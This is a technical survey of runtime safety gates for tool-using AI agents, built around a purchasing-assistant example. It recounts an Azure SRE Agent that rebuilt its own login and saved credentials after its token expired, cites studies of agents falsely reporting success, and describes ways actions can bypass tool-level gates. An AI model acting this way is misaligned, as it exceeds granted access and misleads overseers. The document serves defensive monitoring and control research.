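# Runtime safety checks for autonomous agents at three ranges: the single action, the whole run, and the states still reachable

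## What a runtime check sees: one action, a whole run, or what can still happen

A runtime safety check is software that inspects what an autonomous system is about to do and can block it. It examines actions as they come up during operation, whereas testing and mathematical proof examine a system before it is used. Firewalls and the security kernels of operating systems are old examples. AI developers adopted the idea when they began connecting language models, which are programs that generate text, to email accounts and payment systems, where a mistake has consequences outside the conversation.

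An agent is an AI system that pursues a task by choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. In most recent agents, a large language model chooses the actions and acts through tool calls, each a request to do something outside the model, such as send an email or run a command. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe this loop in the terms of control engineering, with the model as a feedback controller and the software around it as the plant, or the system being controlled. The model is opaque, and operators replace it every few months, so a safety argument about one particular model soon goes out of date, while a check outside the model still applies after the change.

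Nobody specifies an agent's sequence of actions in advance. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that an agent may take different paths through the same task on different runs, and they report paths from a handful of steps to thousands. Early results also affect later choices. For example, a customer record that the agent fetches in its second step can end up in an email it writes in its ninth.

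The trace is the ordered record of the actions that have taken effect in a run, with their results. A blocked call does not appear in it, because it changed nothing outside the agent. The gate checks each proposed action before it takes effect, because a sent email and many bank transfers cannot be recalled. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, defines the gate as a function that takes the trace so far, the proposed action and any classifier scores for that action, and returns a decision to allow the action, block it or substitute another.

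Ray requires a gate to be sound and transparent. A gate is sound if no sequence of proposals can lead to a trace that violates the policy. It is transparent if it never alters a run that would have complied anyway. Achieving both is difficult, though either is easy alone. A gate that allows everything is transparent, and one that blocks everything is usually sound.

A gate can evaluate only the actions that pass through it. *guardscope* (2026) bases its measurements on this limit. For example, an agent that can write and run code might send an email from a script without using the email tool. For now, we assume that every action passes through the gate.

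### A purchasing assistant with three rules

Consider an agent that orders supplies for a company and pays for them by bank transfer. The company sets three rules.

- Rule A: no single transfer may exceed €1,000.
- Rule B: no more than €2,500 may go to one recipient in a day.
- Rule C: the assistant must pay or cancel every order by 17:00. A payment counts once it clears, which takes 45 minutes, and the supplier accepts cancellations until 16:30.

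Suppose the assistant proposes a transfer of €1,200. A single-step check is enough to decide whether this action is acceptable on its own, because it only has to compare the amount in the call with the limit in rule A. A single-step check uses the proposed action and the current situation, but no record of earlier actions.

Suppose the assistant sends a supplier €900 at 10:00 and again at 11:30, then proposes a third €900 transfer at 14:00. Each transfer is €100 under rule A's limit, but the third would raise the day's total from €1,800 to €2,700, which breaks rule B. The third call may have the same tool, recipient and amount as the first, so a check that looks only at the call must treat the two alike. Catching the violation requires a trajectory monitor, a check that uses the trace so far to decide whether the proposed action would complete a violation.

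Ray works through a very similar case, a payments assistant with a daily cap for each recipient. The gate keeps a running total, *spent*, for each recipient on each day, and before a transfer of amount *v* it tests whether *spent + v ≤ cap*. With the figures above, 1,800 + 900 exceeds 2,500, so the gate blocks the call. The date has to come from a trusted clock; otherwise, an agent could get a fresh allowance by misreporting it.

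Rule C requires checking whether the run can still avoid a violation after the action. At 16:35 the assistant proposes a new order. Rules A and B do not apply because no money is being transferred, and rule C's deadline is 25 minutes away. But the supplier stopped accepting cancellations at 16:30, and a payment started now will not clear until 17:20. If the assistant places the order, it will still be open at 17:00 whatever the assistant does next.

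To answer it, a check needs the 45 minutes and the 16:30 cut-off, facts about the world that are in neither the call nor the trace. From these it can calculate that a payment must start by 16:15. An order placed before then can be paid or cancelled, one placed between 16:15 and 16:30 can only be cancelled, and a later one can be neither paid nor cancelled. A check that works this way is called a reachability check. It uses a model of what can happen next to determine whether the run can, or must, still end in a forbidden state, meaning a condition of the world that the rules exclude.

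A check needs to distinguish violations that *can* happen from those that *must*. An order at noon can still end up open at 17:00, because the assistant might forget about it, so a check that blocked every action that could lead to a violation would block all orders. By contrast, an order at 16:35 must end up open. For this assistant, the check should therefore test whether there is still a way to avoid the violation, and whether the assistant or the gate can be relied on to take it.

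The rules also interact. Suppose the assistant has already paid a supplier €1,800 today and at 15:00 orders another €900 of goods from the same firm. It has plenty of time to pay, but paying in full would break rule B, the daily cap, even if the assistant split the payment. Its only option is to cancel the order by 16:30. A reachability check that modelled the clock but not the daily cap would wrongly count payment as a second option.

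### Bad prefixes, deadlines and the limits of stopping

Rules A, B and C are all safety properties, in a technical sense narrower than the everyday one. Let *P* be the set of traces that a policy permits. *P* is a safety property if every trace outside it has a bad prefix, a finite opening stretch that no continuation can turn into a trace in *P*. For rule A, a bad prefix is any trace that ends in a transfer above €1,000. For rule B, the three payments of €900 form one.

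No finite trace can violate the requirement that the assistant eventually pays for every order, because the payment might still come next, however long an order has been open. This is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. Adding a time limit gives the requirement bad prefixes. For "paid or cancelled by 17:00", these are the traces in which the clock reaches 17:00 with an order still open.

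The distinction matters because of a result in Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). The paper studies monitors that watch a program step by step and terminate it when it is about to violate a policy, and it proves that they can enforce only safety properties. By definition, these monitors have no information about future steps or about other runs the program might have taken. Since a program may end at any moment, a monitor must reject an unacceptable stretch of execution even if a later step would have put it right. It must also reject every bad run after a finite time, and it judges each run by itself. Together, these conditions define a safety property.

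Schneider's best-known example is a policy that forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only one bit of memory because it has two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". Reading a file moves it from the first to the second, where any attempt to send ends the program. By contrast, a monitor cannot guarantee that a seller's program will serve a customer who has paid. It can stop the program from doing anything else, but the program may halt.

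The converse of the theorem fails for cases like rule C. Schneider considers a policy that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a set number of seconds. This is a safety property, but a monitor cannot enforce it by stopping the program, because time keeps passing. If the limit is a number of execution steps, stopping the program works again. The purchasing assistant's rule C is like the limit in seconds. It is broken by time passing, without any tool call, so a gate that acts only when the rule is broken will have nothing to block.

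This is also a limit of Ray's more recent theory of gates. Ray treats a blocked call as having no external effect, so blocking is a safe default because it can never complete a bad prefix. That holds for rules A and B, but doing nothing is what violates rule C, and Ray's basic theorem excludes the delay that a block can cause. So the gate must either refuse the order at 16:35 or make sure that somebody cancels an earlier one in time. If the assistant is idle at 16:29, there is no proposed call for the gate to replace, so the system needs a timer that can itself cancel the order.

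The formal definition of a bad prefix covers all continuations, including ones in which a bank payment clears instantly, so the order at 16:35 is not yet a bad prefix. It already is one if we count only the continuations that the bank and the supplier make possible. A reachability check looks for bad prefixes in this second sense, which depends on a model of what can happen. The check can therefore fire before a violation, but it can also be wrong.

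### From halting programs to gating tool calls

Schneider's monitors could only halt a program. *Edit automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) let monitors also suppress individual actions and insert new ones, so they could enforce some policies that are not safety properties. One such policy is that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. An edit automaton can enforce it by holding the payment until the confirmation appears and then releasing both. As Ray shows, a gate in front of an irreversible tool call cannot do this. If it lets the payment through, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it disrupts runs in which the confirmation would have come. Such gates therefore enforce strictly fewer policies than edit automata.

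Halting a machine or holding back its actions does not suit one that must produce an output at every moment. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) addresses this for hardware with a component called a shield, which corrects a wrong output at once and changes as little as possible. The paper's example is a traffic-light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. Both roads may never have green together, and both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches. The example also shows the difference between rules A and B. A table of current inputs and outputs is enough to enforce these two requirements, but a third, that both roads must have red for a moment before green passes from one to the other, requires remembering which road had green before.

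Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, then applied shields to controllers that learn by trial and error. They build the shield from the safety rules and a coarse model of the surroundings, and it permits only actions that leave a safe way to continue. In their example, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before there is anything abnormal to detect, and the shield must keep it out of every state from which it can no longer stop. The order at 16:35 poses the same problem, with a limit on time instead of distance.

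Rule engines for language-model agents followed, starting in 2025, including the rule language in *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025). *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports that most of the defences that ship with agents still evaluate conditions on individual calls or prompts. Some keep state, but they have no common language for policies that span several steps, so developers write each such policy from scratch in code.

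Several papers from the autumn of 2026 apply the older ideas to agents more directly. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) adapts Schneider's monitor to the tool-call trace and blocks as soon as the trace permanently violates a contract. *MENTOR* (2026) applies shielding while the model is generating a call, by adjusting the model's probabilities for the tool name and arguments. Baheri and Wei use an agent's logs to compute an upper bound on the probability that a run reaches irreversible harm within a set number of steps. Under their assumptions, the bound holds with a chosen level of confidence for any model that acts only through the filter.

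### What the wider views add

The case for wider checks rests on the claim, which needs testing, that each wider view catches failures the narrower one misses. *SafetyDrift* (2026) gives the example of an agent that gains access to more and more data and then communicates externally. A system that checked each action independently "would likely approve all of them", though together they leak data. Kaptein and colleagues give a shorter example, a database read followed by an external email. They conclude that ordinary access control, which grants or withholds permissions regardless of what the agent has done, cannot distinguish the harmful use of two permissions from the innocent one. These examples establish that such failures exist, but not how often they occur or how many of them a given monitor would catch.

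Even as a point of logic, the claim depends on what the "current situation" includes. Suppose the bank's interface reports how much each recipient has received today. A single-step check that reads this figure will block the third €900 transfer without any memory of its own, because the bank already keeps the total. Baheri and Wei deliberately do something similar. They reduce the agent's transcript to a short list of true-or-false facts, such as whether an irreversible call has already happened, and assume that these facts and the next action determine the odds of what follows. A designer can therefore ask whether some trustworthy component already keeps the relevant total, and if none does, the check has to keep it.

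A single-step check can also sometimes replace looking ahead. An engineer who has thought about rule C could write "no new orders after 16:30", and a single-step check with a clock would stop the order at 16:35. The engineer would then reason about the future once, in advance, which is attractive where it works. This gets harder as rules interact. Whether to allow the €900 order at 15:00, for example, depends on both the time and the day's payments to that supplier. With dozens of rules, an engineer is likely to miss some of the combinations that a systematic search would find.

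A wider view can also be wrong in ways that a narrower one cannot. If payments take 60 minutes to clear, the last safe moment to start one is 16:00, but a check that assumes 45 minutes will still count payment as a way out at 16:10. Alshiekh and colleagues require the model behind a shield to be conservative, meaning it covers everything the real surroundings might do. That protects against misses (violations that get through) but causes false blocks (harmless actions that the gate stops). If an engineer allows 90 minutes to be safe, the gate will refuse every payment after 15:30, including many that would have cleared in time.

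Evidence from working agents is more limited than the theory. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and found that runtime monitoring is the most mature way to enforce safety rules on language-model agents, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. They gave seven of their nine main findings the lowest grade of certainty because each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains. Their systematic search closed in May 2026, before the contract monitor, Baheri and Wei's filter, and *MENTOR* appeared.

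## Writing the constraints and choosing where to intercept actions

A gate can enforce rules A, B and C only if every payment and every order passes through it. Security engineers call this complete mediation. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) makes it the first assumption of a safety proof for agents that set their own subgoals. The second assumption is faithful normalisation, which means that the effect the gate checks is the effect the system then carries out. The proof applies only to systems where both assumptions hold, so the first engineering question is whether they hold in the system being built.

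### Putting the gate on every path

The gate has to sit where the agent cannot change it or persuade it to allow an action. A rule in the prompt does not meet this requirement because, as *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out, the model reads the rule alongside the text that the rule is meant to govern, and that text can override the rule.

Ordinary code running beside the agent can fail too. Microsoft describes an early test of its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs cloud systems. When its GitHub token expired, the agent read the source code of the software that controlled it, rebuilt the login procedure, asked a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens for reuse, all without an attacker involved. Microsoft then moved the agent's code and tools into a small virtual machine and kept the policy and credentials outside. A tool inside the machine now receives a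 placeholder that works for one call to one destination, and a proxy at the boundary swaps it for the real credential.

The purchasing assistant could use the same arrangement. If only the gate holds the bank credential, the assistant can still write a script that contacts the bank, but the bank will refuse the request. An engineer then only has to check what has access to the credential, which is easier than listing every tool that might lead to a payment.

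The level at which the gate works also matters, because a gate on tool calls misses changes that the agent makes through a script it wrote earlier. *ActPlane* (2026) enforces rules inside the operating system's kernel, where such indirect actions are visible. On its benchmark, it resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times as many violations as the comparison systems and slowed agent workloads by 1.9%. One of those systems also worked in the kernel but gave the agent no feedback, so kernel placement probably does not explain the whole gain.

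A gate at a lower level intercepts more actions but has less information about each. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this a semantic gap: an operating system can control which files a browser writes, but only the browser can control which cookies it sends. Likewise, the kernel would detect an encrypted connection to the bank, but not the amount and recipient required to apply rule B. The two levels work well together because the lower one closes every route to the bank except one, and the gate on that route reads the payment.

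Agents that install new tools during a run make this harder. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves that no analysis can always correctly predict whether a tool written in a general-purpose programming language will attempt a forbidden effect. The practical solution is to run new tools in a sandbox and route any effect they have outside it through the gate.

### Reducing equivalent commands to one form

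A payment of €900 can reach the gate as a call to a payment tool, a form on the bank's website or one line in a batch file. The amount may be in euros or cents, and the recipient may appear as a name or an account number. If rule B adds up payments by the name as typed, it allows €2,500 to "Acme Ltd" and another €2,500 to "ACME Limited".

Normalisation turns all of these into one form, such as *pay(account, amount in cents, day)*, with the day taken from a trusted clock. A batch file becomes several payments. The rules apply only to the normal form, so the engineer writes each rule once.

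Shell commands, the text instructions that operate a computer, are harder to check because the same command can be written in many ways. The normaliser in *AgentTrust* (2026) rewrites a command to show what the shell would run, without running anything. It passes every distinct variant to the rules and keeps the most severe verdict. Some commands depend on the output of another program, which rewriting cannot supply, so a cautious gate would block them or ask a person.

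Faithfulness can fail after a correct check. If the gate parses "1.000" as one euro and the bank parses it as one thousand, the bank pays a thousand euros when the gate approved only one. It is safer for the gate to build the bank's request from the normal form than to forward the agent's original text.

Even that does not cover side effects inside the tools. *Metis* (2026), which describes a runtime that converts model output into typed tool calls, states that it does not establish the absence of hidden side effects. For example, if the supplier's ordering tool automatically charges a deposit, rule B will miss the payment unless the normal form of an order includes it.

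### Recording evidence instead of the agent's report

Rules B and C depend on what has already happened, and an agent's account of this can be wrong. Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, distinguish hard evidence from soft evidence. Evidence is hard if a deterministic program can accept or reject it by checking an outside reference, without access to the agent's internal state, and soft if its value depends on the model having told the truth. For rule C, the assistant's message that it cancelled an order is soft evidence, while the order's status in the supplier's system, which the gate looks up itself, is hard evidence.

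They collected 32 cases, one of them disputed, in which an agent or model reported success and the facts contradicted it. Thirteen involved fabricated content and eight involved broken results. They also examined 12 agent systems. Eleven recorded tool outputs, but only two required evidence before accepting a task as complete, and one of those was a benchmark. The cases were selected because the reports were false, so they can't show how often false reports occur. They do make it hard to defend relying on a trace that the agent writes itself.

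Ng and colleagues also propose chaining the records. Each record carries a hash, a short code computed from its contents and the previous record's hash, so changing a record later invalidates every hash after it. Chaining exposes later changes, but it can't detect an entry that was false when it was written. The gate should therefore write the trace, using data from the bank and the supplier.

Sometimes there is no evidence of whether an action succeeded, as when a transfer times out. *Agenra* (2026), a language for authorising agents' actions, counts every admitted attempt against the quota even if its outcome is unknown. Under rule B, a €900 transfer that timed out would count as €900 spent. The real total therefore cannot pass €2,500, but if the transfer failed, the gate may block a legitimate payment later that day.

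### Sorting constraints by the information they need

Once the normal form and the trace are settled, the engineer can list the inputs each constraint needs. Ray gives a fourth example, a rule that an assistant may never email personal data to anyone outside an approved list.

| Constraint | From the proposed action | From the trace | From a model of the future | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
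| Rule A | Amount | Nothing | Nothing | Code |
| Rule B | Recipient, amount, day | Total already paid to that recipient today | Nothing | Code |
| Rule C | Type of action, order, time | Open orders and payments | Clearing time, cancellation cut-off | Code, if the model is right |
| Email rule | Recipient, text | Nothing | Nothing | Code for the recipient, a judge for the text |

The second column of facts can easily omit something a monitor needs. Zhu and Wang tested their mechanism on 48 harmful runs and 48 matching harmless ones, and compared it with a monitor that had the complete history of effects and the planned continuations. That monitor blocked every bad prefix in its model, but in 11 cases it still let all the operations through because the violation depended on something its trace didn't record, such as whether a piece of evidence was still current.

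Hong, She and colleagues (2026) classified the written requirements for agents in customer service, cars and medical records in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. Of 126 relevant requirements, code could enforce 93, or 74%. Simple checks, such as comparing an argument with a database entry, were enough for 88 of those. The other five needed rules about the order of actions or tracking of information as it moves between tools.

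This is a good reason to build the single-step checks first, but weaker evidence that history rules are rarely needed. All five came from the medical policy, which a language model had written for the study, and a count of rules doesn't measure how much harm each one prevents. The classification also depends on what other components store. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats "identify the customer before opening an order" as a rule about history, but a single-step check could enforce it if the order system kept a trustworthy login flag.

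### Separating what code can decide from what needs a judge

Code can compare an amount with a limit, but it cannot reliably decide whether a paragraph contains personal data, because that depends on meaning. Ray treats such a predicate as having a true value that is unavailable to the gate. A judge, usually a language model or a trained classifier, gives the action a score *s*, and the gate treats the predicate as true if *s ≥ θ*, where *θ* is a threshold. Ray's calibration experiments measure the judge's miss rate and false-alarm rate. With a judge, the gate enforces "no action scoring *θ* or more" exactly but only approximates the intended rule.

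It helps to split a mixed constraint before giving any of it to a judge. In the email rule, code can check whether the recipient is on the approved list. If the recipient is on the list, the gate can allow the email without scoring the text, so the judge's errors affect only emails to other recipients.

Hong and colleagues found four kinds of requirement that code could not enforce: using the right tone, not inventing information, following a set procedure, and applying common sense. Some become enforceable after rewording. One policy told an airline agent not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asked for it. Their replacement, a weaker but more precise rule, blocks the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Code can check that, but the tools stay blocked for a customer who writes "I want my money back for the delay". The rule is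 worth using if a missed violation would be worse than a frustrated customer.

### Which policies a gate can enforce

Suppose now that code can decide every predicate. Ray proves that a gate can enforce a policy soundly and transparently, provided the policy permits at least one trace, exactly when two conditions hold. The policy must be a safety property, and the gate's memory must be able to recognise the policy's good prefixes, which are the finite traces that still have a compliant continuation.

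One direction of the proof shows how to build the gate. The gate runs a recogniser for good prefixes alongside the agent and blocks exactly those actions that would make the recogniser reject. The resulting trace never violates the safety property, because any trace that did would have a bad prefix. The gate never blocks a compliant run, because all prefixes of such a run are good.

For the other direction, suppose a gate enforces a policy that is not a safety property. Then some forbidden infinite trace *x* has no bad prefix, which means that every finite prefix of *x* is also a prefix of a permitted trace. Suppose the agent proposes the actions of *x* one at a time. At each step, the actions proposed so far could belong to a permitted run, so transparency requires the gate to allow the latest one. The gate therefore allows all of *x*, which contradicts soundness. Randomizing the gate's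 decisions or letting it substitute other actions does not help.

Rule A needs no memory, and a ban on sending anything after access has been revoked needs one bit. Rule B needs a running total for each recipient and day. A gate with room for only 100 totals cannot enforce Rule B for a company with 101 suppliers, because it will eventually treat a supplier that has received €2,000 the same as one that has received nothing. A gate that loses its totals in a restart has the same problem.

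#### Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation

Edit automata can enforce this policy, even though it fails the first condition. A missing confirmation could always arrive later, so no finite trace is a bad prefix. If the payment is irreversible, allowing it and blocking it can both be wrong. Substitution does not help, because a different action would disrupt a run in which the confirmation was going to arrive, and an equivalent payment could still go unconfirmed.

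An engineer can enforce a similar safety property instead. One option is "no payment without an earlier confirmation", which works if the supplier is willing to confirm first. Another is "no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed", which limits the loss to one payment. "Confirmed within 24 hours" is also a safety property, but like rule C it can be violated because time passes, when the gate has no action to block.

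Another option is to make the payment reversible for a while. *Kairos* (2026), a monitor at the boundary between an agent's machine and the outside world, holds changes to stored data until it has checked them. It can also hold a message to an outside party, but the message can't be undone once sent. If the bank can reserve a payment and release it later, the gate can hold the release until the confirmation arrives.

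### Checking whether a rule set can ever fire

A rule set may contain a mistake that prevents it from ever blocking anything, such as a daily cap that reads a total no action updates. Ideally, a tool would detect this before deployment by deciding whether any sequence of actions can lead to a violation. This is harder than enforcement because the tool has to consider all possible runs, while the gate follows only one.

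Ray shows that no such tool can exist for rules with two unlimited counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero. The proof uses the Minsky machine, a simple computer with two counters. Each line of its program halts the machine, adds one to a counter and moves to another line, or tests a counter. If the tested counter is zero, the machine moves to one line. Otherwise, it subtracts one from the counter and moves to another. These machines can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can decide for all of them whether they halt.

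Given such a machine, Ray builds a policy that imitates it. The policy stores the current line and the two counters. Each action called *tick* carries out one instruction, and reaching the halt line counts as a violation. The policy can fire if and only if the machine halts, so a tool that could always determine whether a policy can fire would solve the halting problem. Enforcing this policy is still easy, because the gate only has to carry out one instruction per action.

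The question becomes decidable for a more limited language that still covers caps, quotas and revocation. In this language, counters never go down, and rules compare them only with fixed numbers. An action that names a recipient can read and change only that recipient's counters. Two simplifications then make the search finite.

The first simplification is to treat all totals above the cap as one value. Once a total has passed its cap of €2,500, it can never fall back to it, so the tool doesn't need to distinguish €2,501 from €1 million. In general, a counter *n* with cap *C* can be replaced by *min(n, C + 1)*. In whole euros, that leaves 2,502 values for rule B. The second is that the tool needs to examine only one recipient. If a long run breaks some recipient's cap, deleting all payments to others leaves a shorter run that breaks it too.

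The problem is then in PSPACE, meaning it can be solved with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. The running time may still grow exponentially, because adding one digit to a cap multiplies the number of values by ten. Daily limits fit because each day gets a new counter, so no counter has to be reset.

A rule can easily fall outside this language by accident. One way is to let a refund reduce the day's total, which means the counter can go down. Another is to compare two counters, as in "Never pay out more than has come in." Neither rule is necessarily undecidable by itself, but Ray's guarantee no longer applies. An engineer can still search all runs up to some length. This will find many rules that can fire, but it cannot prove that a rule that didn't fire during the search never will.

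### Turning written policies into formal rules

Most policies start as prose, and developers increasingly use language models to translate them into code. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a typical process. One model writes rules in Cedar, an access-control language. A conventional program then checks the rules for syntax errors, contradictions, rules that can never apply and references to things that do not exist. A second model compares the meaning of the rules with the original text, and the first model revises them.

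Mondl and colleagues translated the 88-rule medical policy from Hong and colleagues' study, in which people had written code for 23 of the rules, into Cedar. They then replayed recorded runs through the translated rules. Of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record, the rules blocked 94 to 100%. Mondl and colleagues attribute the high rate to broader coverage of the policy. But the runs included ordinary tasks with no attacker, and a rule that banned all changes would have blocked 100%. Two rules, which required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to obtain confirmation before a change, fired 416 times each. The study measured coverage but not whether agents could still do their work, so its results don't distinguish correct blocks from those caused by mistranslated rules. Cedar also keeps no history, so rules about the order of actions need memory from elsewhere.

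Errors of form are easier to catch than errors of meaning. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) reports that models invent entities and attributes, which a program can find by comparing the rules with a list of real ones. Such checks miss errors of meaning. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which most translations into a formal planning language were syntactically valid, but only 24.8 to 34.2% were semantically correct. The rate may not carry over to access rules or newer models, but people can still mistake a rule set that loads without errors for a finished one.

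Back-translation catches some of these errors. A model turns the formal rule back into prose, and a check compares this with the original sentence. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), the check found 26 of 31 remaining errors, or 24 when a model from another family judged. In the errors it missed, the rule had lost a condition or named the wrong object but stayed close to the original wording. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) recommends checking that every requirement has a rule and every rule has a requirement. This finds a missing rule more readily than a missing condition within a rule.

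The source text may also be incomplete. One policy that Kamath and colleagues formalised requires the agent to confirm the customer's identity before doing anything else. Their formal version requires that the lookup succeeded, that the order exists and that it belongs to this customer. The original sentence does not mention ownership, so a literal translation would let any identified customer read anyone's order.

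Short example traces expose many of these mistakes. Suppose a translator has produced a formal version of rule B, and the assistant has already paid a supplier €1,800 today. Four further payments test the main parts of the rule:

- €700 to the same supplier should pass, since the total is exactly €2,500.
- €701 to the same supplier should fail. It will pass if the rule tests the old total and forgets to add the new payment.
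- €900 to a different supplier should pass, unless the translator lost "to one recipient".
- €900 to the same supplier tomorrow should pass, unless the translator lost "in a day".

The person responsible for the policy can judge these examples without reading Cedar or any other formal language. In Zhu and Wang's method, a model may draft the formal contract, but the person giving the task or a trusted policy service must approve it before the gate enforces it.

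## Building the single-step check

Rule A depends only on the amount of one transfer, so its check only has to intercept the call, compare two numbers and respond. AgentSpec, the rule language that Wang and colleagues presented at the software-engineering conference ICSE in April 2026, is a useful example because they tried it on agents that write code, control household robots and drive cars.

### Rule A in AgentSpec

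An AgentSpec rule consists of a trigger, one or more predicates and an enforcement action. The trigger is an event, such as a proposed transfer, a change in the surroundings or the end of the task. Each predicate is a function that returns true or false, usually a few lines of Python. The rule fires when the trigger occurs and every predicate is true. Wang and colleagues give the example of a rule that asks the user to confirm any transfer to someone outside the family. Changing its predicate and enforcement action gives rule A:

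```
rule @transfer_limit
trigger
    Transfer
check
    amount_above_1000_euros
enforce
    stop
end
```

The predicate describes the violation, which is easy to get backwards. If the predicate were *amount_within_limit*, the rule would block every payment within the limit and allow those over it.

Suppose the assistant proposes a transfer of €1,200. AgentSpec works inside LangChain, a widely used framework whose main loop gets an action from the model, runs it and returns the result. AgentSpec interrupts this loop after the model chooses the action and before LangChain runs the tool. It finds the rule whose trigger is *Transfer* and calls the predicate. The predicate reads the normalised amount, 120,000 cents, and returns true because it exceeds the limit of 100,000. The rule fires, and AgentSpec blocks the transfer. For a transfer of €900, the predicate would return false and LangChain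 would run the tool.

The *stop* action ends the whole task, which is awkward if the assistant still has orders to pay or cancel by 17:00. A rule can instead ask the user, run a predefined action, or tell the model which rule it broke and let it choose again. If it chooses again, the assistant might propose two transfers of €600. Rule A allows both, and only rule B limits how far the assistant can keep splitting payments.

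In AgentSpec's formal definition, a predicate triggered by an action needs only that action and the current state, so it is a single-step check. The Python functions that implement predicates can also receive the trace, so a developer could write one that adds up earlier payments. The rule language has no notation for such a sum, so the developer would write it as ordinary code inside the predicate.

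### What the AgentSpec experiments measured

For the code agent, Wang and colleagues used 750 risky instructions from the RedCode-Exec benchmark, 30 in each of 25 categories. They wrote one rule per category, based on the benchmark's descriptions of the risks. The agent refused many of the instructions but called the Python interpreter 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of those calls (79%).

The paper's main result is that AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions. The published counts give 91% if we exclude two categories in which the agent ran code without the flaw it had been told to include. Of the 31 unflagged calls in the remaining categories, 22 involved side-channel vulnerabilities, where a program leaks secrets indirectly, for example through its timing. Despite the high average, the rule for that category flagged only 3 of 25 calls.

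Wang and colleagues also inspected the flagged programs by hand and passed 58 of the 333 as harmless. These included all 24 programs flagged for unsafe deserialisation, which means rebuilding program objects from stored data without checking that data. "Prevented" therefore covers some calls that AgentSpec only paused for inspection. Since every instruction in the benchmark was risky, the experiment cannot show how often the same rules would interrupt ordinary programming.

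The household-robot experiment did include safe tasks. Without AgentSpec, the agent carried out as many as 79% of the dangerous instructions in one category. With 12 rules, it carried out none in any of the ten categories, while its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. One rule, which stops the robot from pouring a liquid unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet, prevented 96 of the 250 risky scenarios.

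In the driving experiment, rules adjusted the car's behaviour instead of stopping it. For instance, when a vehicle ahead came within 10 metres, a rule set new following and yielding distances. With the rules in place, the car obeyed the law in every run of eight scenarios where it had previously broken the law. The rules came from an earlier project that had repaired driving behaviour in the same scenarios, so the result is better evidence that AgentSpec can express such rules than that the rules would work on unfamiliar roads.

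The checks were fast. Evaluating the predicates took 2.83 milliseconds on average for the code agent, whose runs lasted 25.4 seconds, and 1.11 milliseconds for the robot, whose runs lasted 9.82 seconds. These times exclude any wait for a person or a second model to respond.

Wang and colleagues then had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. Its rules flagged 87.26% of the risky code in cases it had not been shown and prevented five of the eight driving violations. Some rules were too narrow, such as one that protected only the configuration files named in the examples. Others were too broad. One banned the robot from pouring at all, even to water a plant.

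Dantas and colleagues rate the AgentSpec study at moderate risk of bias, a grade they give to studies that have a clear method but use curated benchmarks, cover few domains and lack independent replication.

### Allowlists and policies that read live state

An allowlist is a fixed list of actions that may run without further checks. It takes almost no computation, returns a result immediately and always gives the same result for a given action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one in the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The built-in list covers tools that cannot change anything, such as those that read and search files.

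Allowlists are dangerous when an entry is too broad. An entry that allows any Python command permits everything a Python program can do, including making a payment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had added shell commands to their own allowlists, and that entries covering a whole interpreter were common. The new default mode ignores such entries, because otherwise the most powerful commands would skip every later check.

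Many decisions depend on facts that are not in the call. Uploading code to the team's private repository is routine, but the same command leaks the code if the destination is public. A policy can get these facts by reading live state before it allows or blocks the call. Claude Code now checks whether a destination is public before an upload, and fetches the repository's status before a command that could discard unsaved work.

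Microsoft's Agent Control Specification is a general format for policies of this kind. Before each tool call, the program that runs the agent passes a snapshot of the current situation to a policy engine, which returns one of four decisions: allow, warn, deny or escalate. In Microsoft's example, the policy denies a call to send an email if the recipient's address is outside the company. The engine always returns the same decision for the same snapshot, so an auditor can reproduce a decision later.

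This policy covers more than an allowlist, but it is only as fast and accurate as the systems it queries. The facts can also change between the lookup and the action. If the company removes a supplier from its approved list just after the gate reads it, the payment still goes out, unless the bank or the gate locks the relevant records until the payment is sent.

### Guard code written by a model, and rules with weights

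AgentSpec requires someone to write a predicate for every rule in advance. *GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a language model to write the checking code for each request. The model receives the written policy and a log of what the agent did, drafts a plan, and turns it into a short program using functions the developer supplies. The program then runs and returns allow or deny.

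GuardAgent was tested on 316 requests to a hospital database agent, where access depended on the user's role, and on 200 web tasks with rules such as "no car rental without a driving licence". With GPT-4 as the underlying model, it decided 98.7% of the hospital cases and 90.0% of the web cases correctly. When GPT-4 judged the cases without writing code, it got 97.5% and 82.5% right. In one hospital case, a nurse's question required the diagnosis database, which nurses may not use. Without code, GPT-4 added that database to the nurse's permitted list and approved the request, whereas GuardAgent's generated program compared the required databases with the permitted ones and refused it.

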